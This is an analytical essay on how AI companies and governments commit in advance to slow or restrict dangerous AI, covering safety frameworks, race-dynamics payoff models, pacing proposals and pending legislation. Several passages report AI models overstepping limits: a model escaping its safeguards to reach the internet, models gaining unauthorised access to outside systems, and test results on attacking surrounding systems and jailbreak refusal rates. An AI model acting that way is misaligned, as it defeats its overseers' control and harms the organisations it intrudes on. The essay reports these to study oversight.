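The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal, such as getting more exercise, from a plan that ties an action to a situation, such as "if it is 5 p.m. on Monday, I will go for a run". In an experiment published in 2002, Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran gave students information about exercise and heart disease. Some also wrote down when and where they would exercise the following week. Of those who did, 91% exercised, compared with 35% of those who only read the information.

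In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests, with more than 8,000 participants, of plans that set a trigger for action in advance. On average, the plans improved success in reaching goals by 0.65 standard deviations, so the typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. The plans seem to work by helping people notice the moment to act and respond without deciding again.

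Some later results are weaker. A 2024 review of 642 tests, by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. When Katherine Milkman and colleagues prompted employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination, the share who got one rose only from 33% to 37%. Another field experiment, on gym visits, found no effect.

### Why a company is different

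These experiments mostly helped people do things they already wanted to do but might have forgotten or put off. A company that has promised to delay a dangerous model is unlikely to forget, but it may no longer want to keep the promise because doing so has become expensive. The people who made the promise may also have left, and their successors can rewrite it. NASA had a formal rule against launching the shuttle with its O-ring problem unsolved, and managers waived the rule before every flight.

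One reason to decide early is that people have less reason to bend a rule when they don't yet know which project it will stop. Similarly, negotiators in an experiment by Babcock and colleagues judged a case more fairly when they read it before learning which side they were on. Another reason is that people tend to give immediate drawbacks more weight than later ones, which economists call present bias, so they may find it easier to agree to stop a project well before they have to do it.

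Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100, and delaying its release would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 10. Months beforehand, managers compare an expected loss of 20 with a loss of 10 and choose to delay. On release day, the loss from delaying is immediate, while the loss from the model is distant. If managers now give later losses only 40% of their weight, they compare 8 with 10 and release the model, although they have learned nothing new.

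Deciding early also has a drawback, because people write the rule when they know least. A threshold from 2023 might describe a danger that turned out to be minor, or miss one nobody had thought of. Companies therefore need some way to revise their rules, but they can also use any revision process to escape them.

### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In its basic form, a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky now works on Anthropic's version of such a policy as an employee there, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

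A commitment of this kind needs a capability that triggers it, a test that detects the capability, an action to take, and someone who can verify that the developer ran the test and took the action. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six triggers, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research.

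Testing for these abilities directly would be dangerous or impossible, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Karnofsky suggests easier tests that any model with the dangerous ability would pass. The developer can rule the danger out if a model fails, but has to investigate further or assume the model is dangerous if it passes.

The warning level also has to be lower than the dangerous level, because a model can improve between tests. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six months, a model could become 2.8 times as capable between tests, so the company should set its warning level at about a third of the dangerous one.

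Measurements near a threshold are easy to dispute. According to the AI education company SmarterX, a doubling in the rate of progress triggers Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate had roughly doubled. A company with a result that close can argue that it has or hasn't crossed the threshold, and it has an obvious reason to prefer the conclusion that requires no action.

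### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, had its most serious test in August 2026, when the company was developing a model called Astra. The framework's highest rating is Critical. The commitment had these parts:

| Part | In Astra's case |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal |
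| Test | Hacking benchmarks, and expert assessments on a well-protected browser and operating system |
| Action | Stronger safeguards, both during development and before release |
| Verification | OpenAI judges both the model's rating and its safeguards, though it also planned for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities |

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model's written reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent.

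Further tests removed the doubt. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of an operating system. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

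The release came 27 days after the first warning. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified new controls immediately and continued only the work on Astra that met them. This may fit the framework's wording, but it let the company satisfy the rule quickly.

The commitment can explain only part of the slowdown that August, and OpenAI hasn't said how much. OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, and restarted its largest held-back run on 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to that incident too.

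The evidence on Astra's safeguards was encouraging, but OpenAI still had to judge whether they were good enough. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, while its predecessor did so 56% of the time. OpenAI didn't report these results against a refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to failing.

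OpenAI published an embarrassing finding within a day, delayed parts of the work and restricted the strongest hacking tools to selected testers. It also accepted that its safeguards may interrupt some customers' legitimate tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company with no framework might have done the same after that summer's events. Still, OpenAI's published definition of Critical made it harder for the company to describe Astra as just another improvement.

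### How the promises changed

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

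All three companies have since loosened their policies in some respects and strengthened them in others:

| Company | What it loosened | What it added or carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Left sophisticated insiders out of a security standard (May 2025); dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do (February 2026) | Applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons (May 2025); promised regular risk reports (February 2026) |
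| OpenAI | Stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones (April 2025) | Delayed parts of Astra's development and release (August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Made its use of some safeguards depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones (February 2025) | Added deceptive behaviour by AI (February 2025) and harmful manipulation (September 2025) |

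OpenAI's rules for release also became less exact. Under the 2023 version, the company could release a model only if safeguards brought its rating down to Medium. For Astra, that would have meant a drop of two levels. The 2025 version removed the Medium rating and requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

Anthropic made the largest retreat in February 2026. Frontier Voices' *What the people building frontier AI actually said*, a collection of statements by AI leaders, says the company dropped a founding pledge never to train a model without safety guarantees. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

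Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause by one company would only let a more careless one take the lead. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it. Some opponents of AI development had argued from the start that such policies mainly made further scaling look acceptable. The February revision gave them better evidence, because it removed the promise when models were becoming capable enough for it to matter.

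Enforcement has been weak even where the wording of commitments stayed the same. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the power to settle the dispute.

### Two companies in a race

The companies gave competition as a reason for several of these changes. A simple model with invented numbers shows why it is such a strong one. Two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed they share it equally, and if only one races it gets 80. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys the market is 5% if both go slowly, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. A company that races alone can therefore expect 0.85 × 80, or 68. In each cell below, company A's expected payoff comes first:

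| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 47.5, 47.5 | 17, 68 |
| **A races** | 68, 17 | 40, 40 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 40, although each would get 47.5 if both went slowly. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. Anthropic made the same argument about itself when it called in June for a way to pause, according to a summary from Fudan University.

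So far the model counts a catastrophe only as lost business. Suppose each company also suffers a further loss of L, which might stand for the lives of its staff and everyone else. If B goes slowly, A should too when

47.5 − 0.05L > 68 − 0.15L, which simplifies to L > 205.

If B races, A should still go slowly when

17 − 0.15L > 40 − 0.20L, which simplifies to L > 460.

Whatever its rival does, a company will race if it estimates the loss at below 205 and slow down if it estimates the loss at above 460. Between those figures, it will do what it expects its rival to do. A conditional promise ("we will slow down if you do") can work in that range, provided each company can check on the other.

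Few people who believe extinction is a real risk would value that loss at less than five times the AI market, so on these numbers executives who warn of extinction should be willing to slow down alone. They can reply that the numbers are wrong. If others would take a company's place and leave the total risk unchanged, the company achieves nothing by slowing down alone, however large L is. So the case for acting alone depends on how much of the danger comes from the company itself, and that share is larger for a leader than for a company far behind.

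A government could also change the result, without changing anyone's values, by penalizing companies that race. If L is zero, racing gains a company at most 23, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 23 would make going slowly the better choice. If regulators caught only half of the companies that raced, the penalty would have to exceed 46.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps to escape this problem. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

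Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can now use extra time to study these faults, and he believes a year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk.

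Rivals answered quickly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman also said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already disagreed with the July calls for pacing, arguing that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions, Semafor reported.

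Agreeing in public was easier than agreeing on a method. Competitors who jointly limit their output may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let them discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished such individual exemptions in 2004. By October, Altman was presenting three proposals for pacing to employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

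At the end of November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One possible trigger is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning at length. An agreement would need a better measure, or companies would argue about whether they had reached the limit.

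### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related work.

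Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps build the next.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to make separate estimates for superintelligence:

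| Measure | What it would delay | Median or central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
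| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start the postponed run with better ones. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, though researchers can still use the previous model, which is only a little worse. None of these measures produces anything close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

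All the figures depend on one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, so the two sets of estimates don't confirm each other. The figures also measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a thief from copying its next model, the delay could remove far more risk than you would expect from the three-day figure.

Other critics compared the promises with the danger Amodei describes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then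 build powerful AI first.

The November promises only partly follow Karnofsky's scheme. The 14-day wait has a trigger and an action, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and could end it. The pretraining delay followed a recent decision to demand a higher standard, and no threshold published in advance required it. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He promises the most drastic action available but gives no test for when that condition is met.

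Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found Guidelight AI Standards, had seen the same weakness in the summer's pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's behaviour in September supports his point. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, but only after one had got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei says Anthropic's November delay was not a reaction to an incident, though by then its models too had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

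### Whether an interested company should set the pace

Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but is the wrong person to set the pace. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them when they get in its way. For example, a rule that makes every company adopt tests Anthropic already runs is a bigger burden for its rivals than for Anthropic. Karpf also observed in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion two months later, in the largest initial public offering on record.

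The history of the frameworks supports this objection's point about revision. OpenAI and Anthropic each included an exception that depends on what rivals do, and Anthropic rewrote its policy when the original promise became inconvenient. Karpf also thinks embedded evaluators will fail without the threat of large government fines. This fits the payoff table, where a penalty changes the best choice even for a company that cares only about money.

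Amodei's defenders can answer that he isn't asking to set the pace himself. In the November essay he calls for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about state laws and liability. These two positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect Anthropic, because they expose it to more regulation and more lawsuits.

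The waiting period is another reason to doubt the claim that every proposal favours Anthropic. A company with the best model loses the most if it can't use that model for research, while a rival that is catching up might not trigger the rule at all. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the plan to cost the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons.

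Amodei defends staying in the lead as a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to companies competing with it for staff and customers. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, and that its success also pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic's example would do more harm than good even if its motives were perfect.

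A self-interested proposal can still be good, and governments can adopt its useful parts without trusting its author. They would have to choose a trigger that companies can't easily dispute. Lifland's group prefers capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which inspectors could measure, over blocking a model until its developer shows that it is safe. Lifland still supports giving governments the power to block models. He expects many of these decisions to be contested because the science of assessing the risks is immature, but he would rather have a government make them than the company that wants to release the model.

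## Why governments act late on warnings

A government that blocks a dangerous model doesn't lose customers to a rival, as a company might. But the politicians in charge have to win elections, and they usually have to fund disaster prevention long before anyone can see a benefit.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared US spending on natural disasters with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, and doubling that spending before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average. Spending on preparedness won no votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of later damage.

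The $15 figure may be too high. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal grants for protection against disasters saved $6 for every dollar spent. Either figure would justify spending much more, yet federal authorities spent only 3% of their disaster money on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

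Most prevention also shows no benefit before the next election. If a severe flood has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 92% chance that none will happen during a president's four-year term. A president who builds flood defences will probably spend a lot of money on them and leave office before a severe flood happens.

Voters may have better reasons than short-sightedness for not rewarding prevention. In a 2019 paper, *Preventing Prevention*, the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued that even rational voters might not reward it, because they can't tell whether the money was needed or wasted. The study that Route Fifty describes traced opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparing, rather than a lack of experience with disasters. If that also holds for AI, a small AI disaster might change voters' minds less than people waiting for one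 expect.

Extinction is an extreme case, since nobody would be left to punish the government that had failed to prevent it.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

If people prepare well and nothing happens, they may conclude that the danger was never real, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not. If it is real, it causes a disaster 90% of the time when nobody prepares and 5% of the time when people do. If no disaster happens, the chance that the danger was real falls from 50% to 9% when nobody prepared, but only to 49% when people did. A quiet outcome after preparation is therefore almost no evidence either way.

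The year-2000 computer bug is the best-known example, though a disputed one. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, by a common estimate, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A US Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug had been wasted, since countries and small businesses that had done little also had few failures. Comparing them with those that prepared is the right method, but countries that did little often relied less on old computers, and they could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. The bug did harm where people missed it. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant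 women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Both sides could be partly right. Repairing the computers in banks and power stations may have been well worth the money, even if checking every office computer was not. The strongest evidence came from tests before 2000, in which engineers set clocks forward on unrepaired systems and watched what failed. Evaluators can do something similar with AI by testing a model with and without a safeguard and publishing both results. Without such evidence, people who predicted a disaster that never came can always claim that their warning prevented it.

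### The evidence dilemma

Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and more than 100 other experts describe an "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may address the wrong problem and get stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

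Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that AI policy should be based on evidence. Rules based on guesses can burden useful products and give the public false confidence. They wanted governments to help produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose their safety practices, protecting outside researchers and tracking harms after a model's release.

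In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree with the broader movement for evidence-based AI policy that evidence is irreplaceable. But they argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. Such a standard also favours companies, which hold much of the evidence about their own models. Tobacco companies called for more research in the 1960s to delay regulation, and a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Fossil fuel companies used the same tactic in the 1980s.

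People have misused demands for evidence, but honest scientists make them too. One way to tell honest demands from dishonest ones is to ask what evidence would be enough, and whether the person supports rules that would produce it. Bommasani and colleagues pass this test, and Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators, many of them similar to theirs, such as incident reports and independent audits. It is harder to take people at their word if they oppose both limits on AI and the disclosure that might justify those limits, or if they demand limits but can't name a result that would make them unnecessary.

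### The Montreal Protocol

Governments did once agree on a costly precaution before scientists had fully proved the danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and that the chlorine would destroy ozone. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued to grow.

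In March 1985, countries signed a treaty in Vienna on protecting the ozone layer. It committed them to research but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or the Sun was responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators did not discuss the ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it.

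On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Two weeks later, scientists who had sent aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing it. When they signed, the governments already had 13 years of research on how CFCs damage ozone, and the remaining doubt was mainly about how much damage to expect and how soon.

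The low cost of acting also helped. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, Sunstein cited US government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country more than $3.5 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986, while it was developing substitutes.

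| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts could explain the danger before it did great harm | Yes | Yes, but they disagree far more about its size |
| A few companies made most of the product | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Outsiders could measure the product | Yes, through production records and air samples | Partly. They can count chips, but can't easily see what companies do with them |
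| Companies could sell a substitute | Yes, within a few years | No. Nothing else does the same work |
| A country gained by acting alone | Yes, at least the United States | Disputed, because a rival might take the lead |
| The danger grew slowly | Yes, over decades | Probably not |

The lack of a substitute for AI and the fear of a rival matter most, because together they mean governments would give up far more by limiting AI than by limiting spray cans. Speed also matters. Governments took 13 years to get from the first scientific warning to the protocol, and the same delay starting now would last until 2039.

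The protocol's members review the science at least every four years and can tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty, an arrangement that would be easy to copy. They agreed in 1990 to end the use of CFCs, and in 1992 rich countries brought the deadline forward to 1996. Regular review reduces the evidence dilemma because governments can start with a modest measure and strengthen or relax it as they learn more. Monitoring helps to ensure that members comply. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

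### The White House and the warnings of autumn 2026

The day after Amodei published his September essay, President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and wanted companies to take the lead on safety. On 14 September, Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

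David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied to Amodei and Altman. He wrote that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge legal claims, so their motives weren't purely altruistic.

People who call the warnings exaggerated are disputing how large the danger is, while Johnson's argument about China is about how much an American slowdown would reduce it. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the danger could therefore agree with Johnson. Sacks has a point that a company can slow down without a law, but this achieves little if a rival takes its place.

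Two weeks later, Trump signed an agreement with the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, has the signatures of the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

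- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This is a sensible design, since bad news can reach the board by several routes. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

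In early October, President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). On 3 December, its chairs and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

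The administration responded quickly by the standards of government. But nothing happens to a company that misses a deadline under the accord, and each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that led to false pollution readings in Gujarat. In mid-September, before the accord existed, ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, joined Consumer Reports and others in telling Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would fall short. They asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits.

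### The bills before Congress

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). States have moved faster, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 23 September with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it had little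 chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

The bill's definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Models already surpass nearly everyone at mathematics but fail at some tasks children can do, so a court would need a much more exact test.

Three narrower bills were pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

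| Proposal | What it would add | When the government could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a new department | During development, through a pause until safety rules exist |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, and liability when models take unintended actions that affect others | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it |
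| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A licence for each advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Checks by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | When a model appears dangerous |

None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

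The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop frontier models. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

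Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, so if the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If AI capabilities keep doubling every four months, models will by then be about 23 times as capable as when the bill passed. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, before most of the law would apply. A regulator does need time to hire evaluators and write standards. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but a secretary who serves a sceptical president may not use them.

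Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the bills' chances, though Trump could veto them. Most Americans want mandatory safety standards, but few rank AI among their top issues, so a politician who puts off a vote probably loses little.

### Resilience instead of a slowdown

Some researchers think governments should focus mainly on measures other than slowing AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) centres on proposals to reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and his co-authors call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

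Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is powerful and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect it to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, which they think is slowly. AI may soon discover many new drugs, for example, but each will still need years of clinical trials. Enthusiasts tend to ignore such obstacles, while defenders of existing institutions treat them as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

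They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, making one company's model safe, or delaying it, does little about the others, and society needs defences that work whoever controls the AI. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from any hacker, human or AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

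Resilience has a large practical advantage because much of it would be worth having even if fears about AI proved groundless. A country can also build it without an agreement with China.

Resilience is weaker against the worst outcomes, because nobody recovers from extinction. It helps there only if it stops a disaster from growing that large. Slow institutions limit only the harm that depends on people adopting AI. OpenAI's agents, for example, entered Hugging Face's systems without anyone there having to adopt them. And if organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues believe, they will also be slow to become resilient.

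Part of the disagreement is about whether AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and a run of accepted papers would weaken their case. They have an interest in the outcome because they made the argument while launching a nonprofit to pursue it.

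The two approaches are partly compatible. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. A government could use a delay to strengthen hospitals, banks and power grids, and would waste much of the delay if it didn't.

### Laws that start by themselves

A legislature could also pass a law now that takes effect only when AI crosses a measured threshold. Lawmakers would agree on the response while it was still hypothetical. Anyone who later wanted to stop it would have to win a vote, so inaction would favour safety. Unlike a company's promise, such a law would bind every company in the country.

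The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Regulators can check that number far more easily than they can check whether a model is dangerous. But legislators settled on the threshold in 2023, and companies have since made models more capable by letting them reason for longer after training, which it largely leaves out. The European Commission can change the threshold.

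Economists have more experience with triggers. In 2019 Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to American households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. A rise of that size had occurred early in every US recession since 1970. It occurred again in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Automatic payments that year would have been unnecessary and cost some money, but they would have done little lasting damage.

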